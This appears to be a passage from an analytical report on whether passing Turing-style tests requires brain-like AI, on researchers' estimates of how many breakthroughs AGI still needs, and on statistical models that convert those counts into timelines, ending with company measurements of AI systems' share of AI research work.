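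Zador and colleagues admit that the neuroscience used in AI is often decades old. They call this a missed opportunity, because researchers have learned an enormous amount about the brain since then. But the reliance on old neuroscience could equally mean that the most useful ideas were the simplest and that AI researchers have already adopted them. We can't tell from the history which explanation is right, because few people in AI have seriously tried to use the newer findings.

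Poggio argues for brain research as an investment. Companies have already put many billions of dollars into engineering, so a much smaller sum will make more difference in an area they neglect. Neuroscience may also offer a way forward if engineering alone stops making progress. These reasons make brain research a sensible bet, but they don't show that it is likely to be needed.

### Do better models become more like brains?

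If AI systems grew more brain-like as they improved, they would eventually pass the tests that require brain likeness without separate work on it. At the 2023 panel, Sutskever saw growing evidence that networks and brains represent images and language in similar ways. The findings of the studies that Feather and colleagues reviewed in February 2025 are more mixed.

They again compare the model's predictions with how well one animal's recordings predict another's. If one monkey's recordings predict another's with a corrected score of 0.80 and the model scores 0.72, the model has reached 90% of the consistency between animals. On common tests of object recognition, models reached about 90% in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing, and did nearly as well in the visual cortex of mice.

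They did much worse elsewhere. In the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates, even the best models fell far short of the consistency between animals. They also fell short on brain recordings of people listening to sounds, which were compared using another measure, representational similarity analysis. Researchers calculate how much the brain's responses to each pair of sounds differ, do the same for the model, and check whether the two sets of differences match. Models' predictions of what will happen next in a moving scene also differ clearly from people's.

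At first, advances in AI did make models much better at predicting brain activity. Convolutional networks that engineers trained to classify photographs predicted it better than any earlier model, including HMAX, which was designed to imitate the visual cortex. Deeper networks and networks that learned without labels did better still.

Scores have since often levelled off or fallen. Feather and colleagues report that training on more images has made models behave more like people, but doesn't seem by itself to make their internal activity more like the brain's. They conclude that further progress will probably need new built-in assumptions about how a model should learn, especially for three-dimensional vision and physical action, where extra data has helped much less than with language.

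Some researchers expect all very capable networks to converge on the same way of representing the world. Feather and colleagues reply that the best representation depends on a system's constraints, and that brains and computers have quite different ones. Adding some biological features has made models hear or see more like people, or predict neurons' activity better. But spiking networks, which imitate the way neurons fire, often predict both brain activity and behaviour less well than ordinary networks.

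The evidence therefore doesn't support a steady trend in either direction. Most of it concerns vision, and all of it predates GPT-4.5, so we can't use it to judge whether the models that passed the text-only test are more brain-like than their predecessors.

### Programmes that start from the brain

A few programmes still start from the brain, though they copy different features of it. The Thousand Brains Project is based on the ideas of Jeff Hawkins, one of Zador's co-authors. Hawkins thinks the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of thousands of similar columns, and that each learns its own models of objects by combining what it senses with how the sensor is moving. The columns then in effect vote on what the object is. The project is turning this theory into open-source software that learns by moving and sensing, so it is more relevant to the bodily tests than to the conversational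 ones.

The Astera Institute, a private research foundation, funds work that aims to reach AGI by finding out how the brain computes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies what such a system might be like and how to make it safe. He divides the brain into a large part that learns almost everything from experience and a smaller, older part that supplies innate drives. He thinks builders of brain-like AGI would need to copy the principles of the learning part but not its detailed wiring. The drives would matter more for passing as human, since they shape what people want and how they treat one another.

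Whole-brain emulation would copy the most of the brain. Researchers would map a brain's neurons and connections, then simulate the whole system on a computer. In principle, they could do this without understanding how the brain produces intelligence. They already have a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, but by the round numbers Perona gave the panel, a fly has about 100,000 neurons and a person about 100 billion, a million times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience.

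Progress in LLMs is a poor guide to when any of these programmes might succeed, because each depends on discoveries about the brain as well as on computing power. Poggio, whose research draws on both neuroscience and computing, told Brain Inspired that about ten years earlier he had guessed that AGI or something like it was 50 years away. He said he would probably keep to that estimate, which leaves about 40 years, though he now feels AGI may come faster. This is his personal guess about AGI by any route, not an estimate for brain-based research in particular.

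### What each test requires

| Test | Likeness to the brain | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's text test | Unnecessary | Transformers have passed short versions |
| Separate contests, as in the I-athlon | Unnecessary | They reward performance, however the machine achieves it |
| Total Turing Test | Probably helpful | Machines are weakest at using a body |
| Cognitive decathlon | Probably helpful for the events, required for biovalidity | The events judge behaviour, and biovalidity judges the computations |
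| Embodied Turing test | Probably helpful | Animals already solve the problems of control that the test sets |
| Turing++ questions | Required by definition | The model's activity must correlate with brain recordings |
| NeuroAI Turing test | Required by definition | The model must be as close to individual brains as they are to one another |

Imitating the brain would probably help with the bodily tests, where engineering is weakest. Developers have much less human data for these tests than they had for text, so ideas about how animals control their limbs could save them a lot of trial and error. Enough robot data or good enough simulations could make those ideas unnecessary, as internet text did for language. The decathlon also requires humanlike mistakes, but these don't necessarily require a brain-like design, since even a simple network showed the Stroop effect.

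Even when a test requires an AI to resemble the brain, developers can choose how to achieve that. Ordinary image-recognition networks came close to the pass mark in some visual areas of the brain, although their designers were mainly trying to classify photographs. But nobody can run the Turing++ or NeuroAI tests without brain recordings, and a test of the whole brain would need recordings from many areas during many kinds of behaviour. The date of a pass therefore depends on how quickly neuroscientists get better at measuring brains, however quickly AI improves.

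## How many more breakthroughs do researchers say are needed?

Few researchers say how many breakthroughs are missing. Poggio said "many" in 2015 and 2016, because the brain uses separate parts for separate abilities. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until 2026 and now chairs it, says one or two, or perhaps none. Most others say only whether present methods are enough. All of them were talking about AGI or human intelligence in general, so their estimates don't apply directly to a Turing-style test.

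### Many Nobel prizes

Poggio based his remark that intelligence is "not one but many Nobel prizes" on brain research. People looking at a photograph can say what is in it, who is in it, and what one person may be thinking about another. Neuroscientists have found that these answers draw on different abilities, which are often fairly independent and often correspond to separate modules in the brain. Poggio inferred that intelligence is a set of solutions to separate problems, much as Marvin Minsky had described the mind as a society of simpler parts. He wrote in 2015 that there was therefore little reason to fear the sudden appearance of a superhuman machine, since its abilities would have to come from many different technologies.

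He compared "intelligence" with "life". In the first half of the twentieth century, popular science journals wrote about "the problem of life" as if one discovery would solve it, whereas biologists now work on many great problems. But a few discoveries, such as the structure of DNA, helped with many of those problems at once, and research on intelligence could go the same way.

Poggio made the same argument in an undated interview with OpenGov Asia, apparently from before ChatGPT. He said that one part of the brain recognises what other people are thinking and whether they are happy, and a separate part handles what he called robotics. He therefore expected intelligence to require many breakthroughs. He also discussed whether a machine might be indistinguishable from a smart secretary in 15 or 20 years, and thought it might take longer if the machine had to perceive human emotions.

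The number of modules in the brain is a poor guide to the number of breakthroughs AI needs. Two regions of the brain may do different jobs because they receive different inputs, even if both learn in the same way. Hawkins's theory that the neocortex consists of thousands of similar columns is one version of this idea. An engineer who discovered the shared way of learning would need only one breakthrough to get both abilities. Engineers may also find a method that doesn't divide the work as the brain does.

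### What became of the street market

Readers can check Poggio's argument against an example he and Meyers used in 2016, a photograph of a street market. They wrote that a deep-learning network might find the faces and people in the photograph but could not answer questions about what the people were doing or why they had come. They said each question on their list corresponded roughly to a distinct module in the brain. Their goals for the next few years and beyond included systems that could make up a story to explain a video and answer questions about earlier answers.

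Multimodal models, which are LLMs that also accept images, now attempt all of these questions. A user can upload a photograph and ask what is going on, why the people are there, or what they may do next. The developers trained a single large network on text and pictures together, and it both recognises trousers and guesses at motives, without a separate program for each.

Some evidence suggests that the answers are humanlike. In Zhang and colleagues' study, judges could barely tell GPT-4o's captions, object names and conversation from people's. Those tasks cover "What is there?" and part of "What are they doing?", but not "Why are they there?" or "What will they do next?". *Beyond pass or fail* covers some of the social side. GPT-4 and GPT-5 correctly explained what characters were thinking, but only in written stories. Nobody in either study could ask the models a second question about a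 picture.

Testing a current model on the original photograph would show little about its abilities, because Poggio and Meyers published the photograph with a description of what people see in it, and the model may have learned both during training. A fair test would use new photographs and follow-up questions, and compare the model's answers with those of people who had not seen the photographs before.

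Even so, one general method has made much progress on several problems that Poggio counted separately. Developers needed the transformer, training on huge collections of text, and a way to turn pictures into a form the network could process alongside words, but those are far fewer ideas than there are questions on the list. His argument therefore overestimated how many breakthroughs engineers would need for humanlike answers about pictures.

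It may still be right about the other half of the Turing++ questions, which cover likeness to the brain and to child development. A machine can now guess that the three people around the stroller are a family, but a good answer is no evidence of either likeness. The researchers described their goal as the science of intelligence rather than its engineering, and Nobel prizes in science go to people who explain things. Nobody has yet explained how the brain works out that the three people are a family.

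### One or two, or perhaps none

Hassabis has repeated his estimate several times, but over a few months he became less sure that AGI needs any breakthroughs. According to TeamDay's summary, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, he told Axios in December 2025 that AGI would take one or two more "transformer-level breakthroughs" as well as scaling, which means training larger models with more data and computing power.

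Hassabis gave a fuller answer in a January 2026 interview at Davos, published as Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026). He said that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, or that AGI might need one or two more big innovations, and that if pushed he would choose the second. For him, the only question was whether foundation models would be the whole of an AGI or just a key part.

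By April he thought that one or two big ideas might be left at most, with about a 50-50 chance that there were any, according to StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), a transcript of his talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator. Taken literally, this means a 50% chance of zero and a 50% chance of one or two, for an average of between 0.5 and 1. In another interview he allowed for a few more, though fewer than five.

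Hassabis has since brought his forecast forward. In May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) linked his expectation of AGI by about 2030 to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. In October he shortened the forecast to two to three years in a magazine profile, which also appeared in Mint as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes this partly to progress with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. He may now think fewer breakthroughs are needed, or that the same number will come sooner.

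Memory is the clearest example of why he thinks a new idea may be necessary. A model's context window contains everything it can take into account at once. Developers have made these windows very large, and Hassabis calls the practice of putting everything into them "brute force". A window of a million tokens, the small units into which a model divides its input, can hold only about 20 minutes of live video if the system records all of it. At that rate, one month of a person's waking hours would need about 1.4 billion tokens:

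30 days × 16 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 20 minutes × 1 million tokens ≈ 1.4 billion tokens

Even if a machine could store that much, it would have to search for the one relevant moment each time it made a decision, which Hassabis says would take considerable computation. People have a working memory of about seven digits, but their brains keep what is important and fit it into what they already know. During sleep, the brain replays important episodes to learn from them. DeepMind borrowed this idea for its 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, which replayed its successful attempts many times.

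Continual learning may require a smaller breakthrough than it seems. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind's game-playing programs had already done this in a narrow way, by building on knowledge they had gained earlier. Nobody knows whether the same techniques would work in the real world, which is much messier than a board game. If they did, people could reasonably disagree about whether to count that as a breakthrough or an extension of an old method.

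### A list longer than the count

Hassabis names more missing abilities than missing breakthroughs. In April he listed continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency. His example of inconsistency, in Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), is that models win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then get elementary mathematics wrong. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) adds learning from a few examples to the list. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on an internet forum, adds world models, which let a system predict how a situation will develop and what its own actions would do.

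One or two breakthroughs could still be enough if a single idea produced several of these abilities, or if ordinary improvements produced most of them. One breakthrough might produce both memory and continual learning, because a model that kept learning from its conversations would also remember them. Another might produce both world models and long-term planning, since Hassabis thinks robots will need to imagine many possible courses of action before choosing one. But he hasn't said which breakthrough would produce which abilities, so nobody can check whether one or two would be enough.

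*Google DeepMind CEO*, heise online's report on the Kantrowitz interview, says that AI needs "several breakthroughs" and names continuous learning, more efficient context windows and long-term planning. But Hassabis gave those as examples of what one or two breakthroughs might provide.

The list can also grow as systems improve. Hassabis plays chess against Gemini and reads the reasoning it writes before each move. Sometimes it evaluates a move, labels it a blunder, fails to find a better one, and plays it anyway. He thinks the model may lack something like introspection. Nobody could have noticed this fault in a model that didn't reason step by step. He also says the lack of continual learning now stops agents from completing whole tasks by themselves, a limitation that mattered less when people used models only to answer single questions.

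A longer list doesn't necessarily mean AGI is further away, because some of the new faults may be small. Hassabis thinks one or two "tweaks" might fix the reasoning. But a count of only the gaps visible today will probably miss some that appear later, which is a reason to treat "one or two" as a low estimate.

### What ARC-AGI-3 suggests

Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 are a reason to think the count could be too high instead. This benchmark, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

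In March, working out an unfamiliar game would have been an obvious entry on any list of things AI couldn't do. Six months later, a model could do much of it. We can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI and Anthropic found a new idea or improved the methods they already had. But the two competitors made large gains within a few months of each other, and steady improvement of shared methods explains that more easily than one company's secret breakthrough.

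Astra's 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the games to a model and passes on its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Efficient use of context is one of the problems for which Hassabis thinks AI may need a breakthrough, but in these games, good engineering of the software around the model was apparently enough to solve it. The software didn't give Astra continual learning in Hassabis's stronger sense, which would require the model itself to change with experience.

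Scores on these games are limited evidence about broader Turing-style tests. The games have definite rules and goals, unlike most human interaction, and they don't involve speech, a body or months of shared history. Developers could also prepare for this type of game once the benchmark was public. A high score shows that a system can solve the games, but not that it plays them as a person would. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

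### Researchers who don't give a number

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI needs a different foundation. At Davos in January 2026, Kahn reports, he said LLMs have been so successful because "language is easy". They can pass a bar exam and write code, but we still have no domestic robots or cars that can drive themselves everywhere. LeCun says this is because LLMs can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world, which a system must be able to do in order to plan.

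LeCun wants to train world models on video. They would predict something closer to objects and concepts, rather than every pixel of each frame as some existing video models try to do, so they wouldn't have to guess every detail of a scene. This counts as at least one breakthrough, and a large one, because it would replace the central method of today's AI. His argument fits the results so far in one respect, since LLMs have passed short text tests while robots are nowhere near passing for people. But it doesn't rule out LLMs as one part of a system that also has a world model, which is roughly what Hassabis expects.

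Ilya Sutskever, who has left OpenAI, also expects new research to matter more than scaling. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people do, and that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, had told Patel a month earlier that AGI was about a decade away, and named continual learning among several things that models lack. Neither said how many new ideas it would take to remove these obstacles.

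Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of LLMs, shares Hassabis's definition of AGI and accepts the reasons Hassabis gave at Davos for thinking it was still some way off. Marcus (2026) concludes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that AGI won't arrive this decade and isn't even close. As of October, Hassabis expected it by 2028 or 2029. The two therefore agree on what is missing but disagree about how hard it will be to supply.

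Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes closest to saying that existing methods are enough. He had predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. Asked at Davos whether he stood by that prediction, he said he didn't think it would turn out to be "that far off", according to A Letter a Day's transcript. That would leave little time to find and develop a new approach, though he could still expect a breakthrough or two to come quickly.

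OpenAI's Sam Altman went further, according to Kantrowitz, telling him that AGI was poorly defined and that he wished everyone could agree that we had already "whooshed by" it. On that view, AGI needs no more breakthroughs, but only because Altman uses a definition that existing systems already meet, and using that definition doesn't bring robots any closer to passing for people.

The only survey evidence here comes from a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This suggests that most of them expected AGI to need something new, but it doesn't show how much. A researcher who thought that AGI needed one modest addition to LLMs could give the same answer as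 one who wanted to abandon neural networks. The phrase "scaling up" is also ambiguous. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling involves innovation too, so he could have answered either way. The survey also came before GPT-5 and the ARC-AGI-3 results, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

| Researcher | Date | Target | Number of breakthroughs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
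| Poggio | 2015–2016 | Human intelligence, including how the brain produces it | Many | Separate abilities use separate brain modules |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | Probably one or two | Continual learning, memory and planning are unsolved |
| Hassabis | April 2026 | AGI | At most two, with about a 50% chance of none | Existing techniques may be enough with small innovations |
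| LeCun | January 2026 | Human-level intelligence | No number, but a completely different approach | LLMs can't predict the results of actions |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Learning as well as people do | No number | Models generalise much worse than people |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | No number | Several abilities are missing, including continual learning |
| Marcus | 2026 | AGI as Hassabis defines it | No number | AI lacks human creativity and physical skill |
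| Amodei | January 2026 | Nobel-level ability in many fields | No number, but few or none implied | He expects it within a few years |
| Altman | Late 2025 | AGI, which he calls poorly defined | None implied | He thinks AI has more or less passed it |

### Why the counts differ

Researchers disagree partly about how big an idea must be to count as a breakthrough. Hassabis reportedly counted only ideas as important as the transformer, which are rare. He left out the "tweaks" that might give a model better control over its own reasoning. Someone else could count a tweak as a breakthrough if that control depended on it, however simple it looked afterwards. They could agree with Hassabis about everything that remains to be done and still arrive at a much larger number.

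The speakers also have something to gain from their answers. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, to build the world models that he says AI needs. Poggio directed a research centre that combined neuroscience with AI, and in his 2015 essay he called for a great expansion of such research. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind has an advantage because its many strong researchers can pursue scaling and new ideas at the same time, so his answer suits his company's strengths. He accused Altman of wanting to turn AGI into a marketing term. He also admitted to Axios that some of his own language about AGI was "a little bit provocative", and that he had chosen it to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously.

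These interests are a reason to give more weight to claims others can check, such as LeCun's claim that LLMs can't plan in the physical world, than to a number given with no explanation of how it was reached. The interests don't make anyone's argument wrong.

A forecast about Turing-style tests depends most on the choice of target. Hassabis wants AGI to match the best that human brains have ever done, including Einstein's theory of general relativity and the art of Picasso and Mozart. He also wants it to have the physical skills of elite athletes. A machine could pass for an ordinary person without any of this, so passing a broad Turing-style test might take fewer breakthroughs than building his AGI. But AGI wouldn't have to hesitate, stress its words or grip a cup as people do, so a machine with every ability on Hassabis's list could still fail the test.

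## How can a number of breakthroughs be turned into a number of years?

To turn a count of breakthroughs into years, a forecaster has to know how often breakthroughs arrive. If AI needs two more and one arrives every six years on average, the average wait is 12 years. But nobody knows the rate, and the answer changes a lot if researchers can work on several problems at once or if progress is speeding up. Two other methods avoid counting breakthroughs, but they depend on assumptions that are just as hard to check.

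### A simple waiting-time model

Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at random, at a steady average rate of r a year, and that AI needs k of them one after another. The wait for the last one then follows what statisticians call a gamma distribution, with a mean of k/r. The chance that the wait is over within t years is:

P(wait ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

Everything after the minus sign is the chance that fewer than k breakthroughs have arrived by then.

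The table uses an illustrative rate of one breakthrough every six years. At that rate, the chance of a breakthrough in any single year is about 15%, however long researchers have waited.

| Breakthroughs needed | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 6 years |
| Two | 6 years | 10 years | 16 years | 12 years |
| Ten | 46 years | 58 years | 72 years | 60 years |

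Hassabis's "one or two" breakthroughs would therefore imply a median wait of 4 to 10 years. Poggio said "many" without giving a number, but if he meant ten, the median would be 58 years.

In the forecast for ten breakthroughs, half of the probability lies within about 13 years of the median. This range is surprisingly narrow because early and late arrivals partly cancel out over a long series. It accounts only for chance variation in when breakthroughs arrive, not for uncertainty about k and r, which is much larger.

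### Changing the assumptions

Researchers don't have to solve problems one after another. If ten teams work on ten separate problems, and each problem takes six years on average, the wait ends when the slowest team finishes. The median is the value of t for which:

(1 − e^(−t/6))^10 = ½

If ten teams work on the ten problems at once, the median is about 16 years instead of 58. But this assumes the field is far more productive, because with ten teams the first breakthrough arrives after about seven months on average. If the whole field can manage only one breakthrough every six years, spreading its researchers over ten problems saves no time, and the median is still 58 years. Some problems also can't be solved until others are. One team can work on the rhythm of artificial speech while another works on a robot's grip, but a robot may need a good world model before anyone can solve long-term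 planning.

The rate may also rise as more people and computers join the work. If it grows continuously by a share g a year, a wait that would have lasted T years at a constant rate shrinks to:

ln(1 + gT) ÷ g

With growth of 10% a year, 58 years falls to about 19, and with 5% to about 27. Shorter waits fall less because the growth has less time to build up. At 10% growth, the 10-year median for two breakthroughs falls only to 7 years.

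More researchers don't guarantee more breakthroughs, because people tend to find the easier ideas first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep improving at the same pace. If the same is true of AI, r might stay constant or even fall as the workforce grows. If it fell by 1% a year, the 58 years would become about 87, and if it fell by 2% a year, the tenth breakthrough would probably never arrive.

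The median wait is misleading when a forecaster is unsure whether few or many breakthroughs are missing. Suppose that two and ten are equally likely, and that breakthroughs arrive one after another, six years apart on average. The median is then about 31 years, whereas it would be 10 years if two were certainly needed and 58 if ten were. The chance that the wait ends between 20 and 40 years from now is only about 14%, so the median falls in a period when success is fairly unlikely. The median also changes a lot when the probabilities change slightly. It drops to about 19 years if the chance that only two are needed rises from 50% to 60%, and rises to about 42 if that chance falls to 40%. A forecaster in this position should give the two possibilities separately, with their probabilities.

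### How often have breakthroughs arrived in the past?

A forecaster can estimate r by listing past breakthroughs and dividing their number by the years they cover. The five advances behind current systems are a reasonable first list. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986. Richard Sutton published a central method of reinforcement learning in 1988, and LeCun's group trained convolutional networks with backpropagation in 1989. The transformer and a method for training deep networks on human feedback both date from 2017. Five advances in about 40 years gives an r of about one every eight years.

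Another historian could easily double the list. It might add these five:

- long short-term memory, a network design for handling sequences (1997)
- AlexNet, which showed how well large convolutional networks could recognise images (2012)
- attention in machine translation (2014)
- residual networks, which made much deeper networks practical to train (2015)
- models that learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering (2024)

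A stricter historian might count only backpropagation and the transformer. The table shows how each choice changes the median wait, assuming breakthroughs arrive in sequence at a constant rate.

| Past advances counted | Average gap | Wait for one | Wait for two | Wait for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation and the transformer | 20 years | 14 years | 34 years | 193 years |
| The five main advances | 8 years | 6 years | 13 years | 77 years |
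| All ten | 4 years | 3 years | 7 years | 39 years |
| The six since 2012 | 2.5 years | 2 years | 4 years | 24 years |

The count and the rate must use the same definition of a breakthrough. Hassabis reportedly had transformer-level ideas in mind, so his "one or two" belongs with the strictest list, which gives 14 to 34 years. A researcher who expects ten smaller breakthroughs should use the list of ten, which gives 39 years. Two large breakthroughs could therefore take about as long as ten smaller ones. Hassabis expects AGI within a few years, so he must think the next big idea will come much faster than past ones, or that AI may not need one.

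Even if everyone agreed on the list, r would still be very uncertain. With five events in 40 years, a 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from about 3 to 25 years. The dates are also debatable. For example, Seppo Linnainmaa published the method underlying backpropagation in 1970, sixteen years before it became popular among AI researchers.

The dates don't fit a constant rate well either. The list of ten contains only one advance between 1990 and 2011 and six since 2012. The field has grown a lot since then, which is a reason to use the recent rate. But people also remember recent ideas better, and some of those six may look minor in twenty years. Not every past advance was a step towards passing for human, and a forecast depends on the rate at which researchers find the particular ideas that are still missing. That rate could be much lower than the rate for AI as a whole.

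### From an idea to a working system

The model covers only the time until somebody has the last idea. Engineers must then make the idea work before a system can take a test, and this delay varies widely. Convolutional networks took 23 years to get from LeCun's work to AlexNet, largely because they needed faster computers and larger collections of images. The transformer took about five years to get from publication to ChatGPT. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first release in September 2024.

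A five-year delay after the last breakthrough raises the median from 10 years to about 15 if two breakthroughs are needed, and from 58 to about 63 if ten are needed. With ten breakthroughs, a five-year delay after each one would add 50 years. But a rate based on past dates already includes much of that time, because researchers often had to develop one idea before they could find the next. Adding the delay only once, at the end, avoids counting that time twice.

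The delay also sets a minimum wait if no breakthroughs are missing. When k is zero, the waiting-time model gives no wait, although engineers may still need years to improve, combine and test existing methods. But a Turing-style test needs only one successful system, so the relevant delay ends when a laboratory has a good enough prototype, which may be years before people can buy it. For a robot, even the prototype takes time, because somebody has to build the hardware.

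### Asking how far the field has come

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, estimates the time left without counting any breakthroughs. He asks experienced researchers how far their own field has come in the past twenty years towards human-level ability, and whether progress has been speeding up. If a field covered a fraction f of the distance in n years and continues at the same pace, the time left is:

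n × (1 − f) ÷ f

A field that covered 5% in 20 years has 380 years to go, and one that covered 10% in that time has 180. The table gives some of the answers Hanson published in *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post that he updated until 2017. The last column applies the formula to each answer.

| Expert and year | Field | Progress in 20 years | Pace | Years left at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
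| Hanson, 2012 | Probability methods | 5–10% | No acceleration | 180–380 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | No acceleration | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | No acceleration | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Accelerating | Over 1,980 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early stages of human vision | 5% | Slowing | 380 |
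| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Accelerating for five years | 180 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Accelerating for five years | 380 |

From the first few answers, Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. His method fits his view that progress isn't "lumpy" in any academic field. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he bases this view on how often researchers cite each paper. If he is right, the waiting-time model is wrong to treat progress as a few large steps. But citations measure importance imperfectly. The transformer changed the field far more than an ordinary paper does, even if it took hundreds of smaller contributions to make it useful.

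Asking experts about their own fields has an advantage, because they know more about past work in those fields than about AI in general. Hanson also asked them to use their field's boundaries from twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't redefine the field around whatever had gone well. But he asked people he happened to meet at conferences and private events, so they aren't a representative sample.

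A more serious objection is that progress may not be linear. If an ability has reached 5% of the human level and doubles every three years, it needs a little over four more doublings, or about 13 years, to reach the human level, whereas Hanson's formula gives 380. The experts' own comments give this objection some support, since the last three to discuss the pace of progress, in 2015 and 2016, all said that it had picked up within the past few years.

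The method's clearest failure so far is in language. Cardie's answer implied that machines would need until about 2093, but LLMs passed short text versions of the Turing test in 2025. Passing such a test isn't the same as matching people in every use of language, but it makes it unlikely that the field still had most of the way to go. The low figures for robotics have held up better, because robots are still far from moving like people. But those figures don't support a wait of centuries, because both roboticists had noticed progress accelerating.

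The forecaster also has to choose which field decides the date. A machine can't pass the Total Turing Test until it can do everything the test requires, so the slowest necessary field would decide the date. In these answers, that field was robotic grasping. In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts instead assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches the human level, a rule that doesn't suit this test.

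### Learning from decades without success

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts instead from how much research people have done without yet producing AGI. His estimate uses no other evidence, because Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that published the report, wanted to know what would be reasonable to believe before looking at how AI works or what it can already do.

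As Epoch AI explains in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the method treats research as a series of trials. Each trial has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is, so every failure is a reason to lower the estimate. In a simple version of this approach, the chance of success within the next m trials is:

m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Here, n is the number of failures so far, and the chance of success on the first trial was 1 in N. Suppose each calendar year since 1956, when AI became an organised field, counts as a trial, and the chance in the first year was 1 in 300. After 70 failures, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10 ÷ 379, or about 2.6%. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 2, the ten-year chance is about 12%. So the starting assumption still matters a great deal after 70 years of evidence.

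The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson also considers counting the work of individual researchers, or the amount of computation, instead of calendar years. If the amount of research doubles every seven years, the next seven years will contain about as much research as all the years before them, so the chance of success in that period is much higher than if each calendar year counted as one trial.

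*Report on semi-informative priors* (Davidson, 2021) combines different versions of its method and gives a central estimate of about 8% for the probability of AGI by 2036. Other reasonable choices gave 1% to 18%. For 2100, the central estimate is 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

Critics object that nobody can say what the "first trial" was, let alone how likely it was to succeed. It is also doubtful that the chance of success stays constant, because researchers in 2026 have far better tools and knowledge than those in 1956. Davidson intends his result as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence, not as a complete forecast, and a great deal of evidence has accumulated since 2021.

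The history of the text-only test shows how large that adjustment can be. From the start of 1950 to the end of 2020, 71 years went by without a convincing pass. The simple formula would then have given a 1.3% chance of success within five years if the first-year chance was 1 in 300, and 6.5% if it was 1 in 2. GPT-4.5 succeeded in 2025. One unlikely success doesn't refute the method, but a forecaster who had looked at how quickly language models were improving would have had good reason to estimate a chance well above 6.5%.

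### Is AI shortening research generations?

None of these calculations accounts for AI systems helping with the research. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published measurements of how much their own systems contribute.

Anthropic rates its research and development tasks on a scale from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None had reached level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, which outsiders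 can't check.

These are shares of the work, not measures of how much faster it goes. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The remaining human work would limit the speed-up. This is already happening at Anthropic, where Claude writes code so quickly that the people who review it have become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The speed-up could be well above 1.35 if AI also helps people work faster on the tasks it doesn't lead.

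*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had much more computing power. People still stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these figures suggest.

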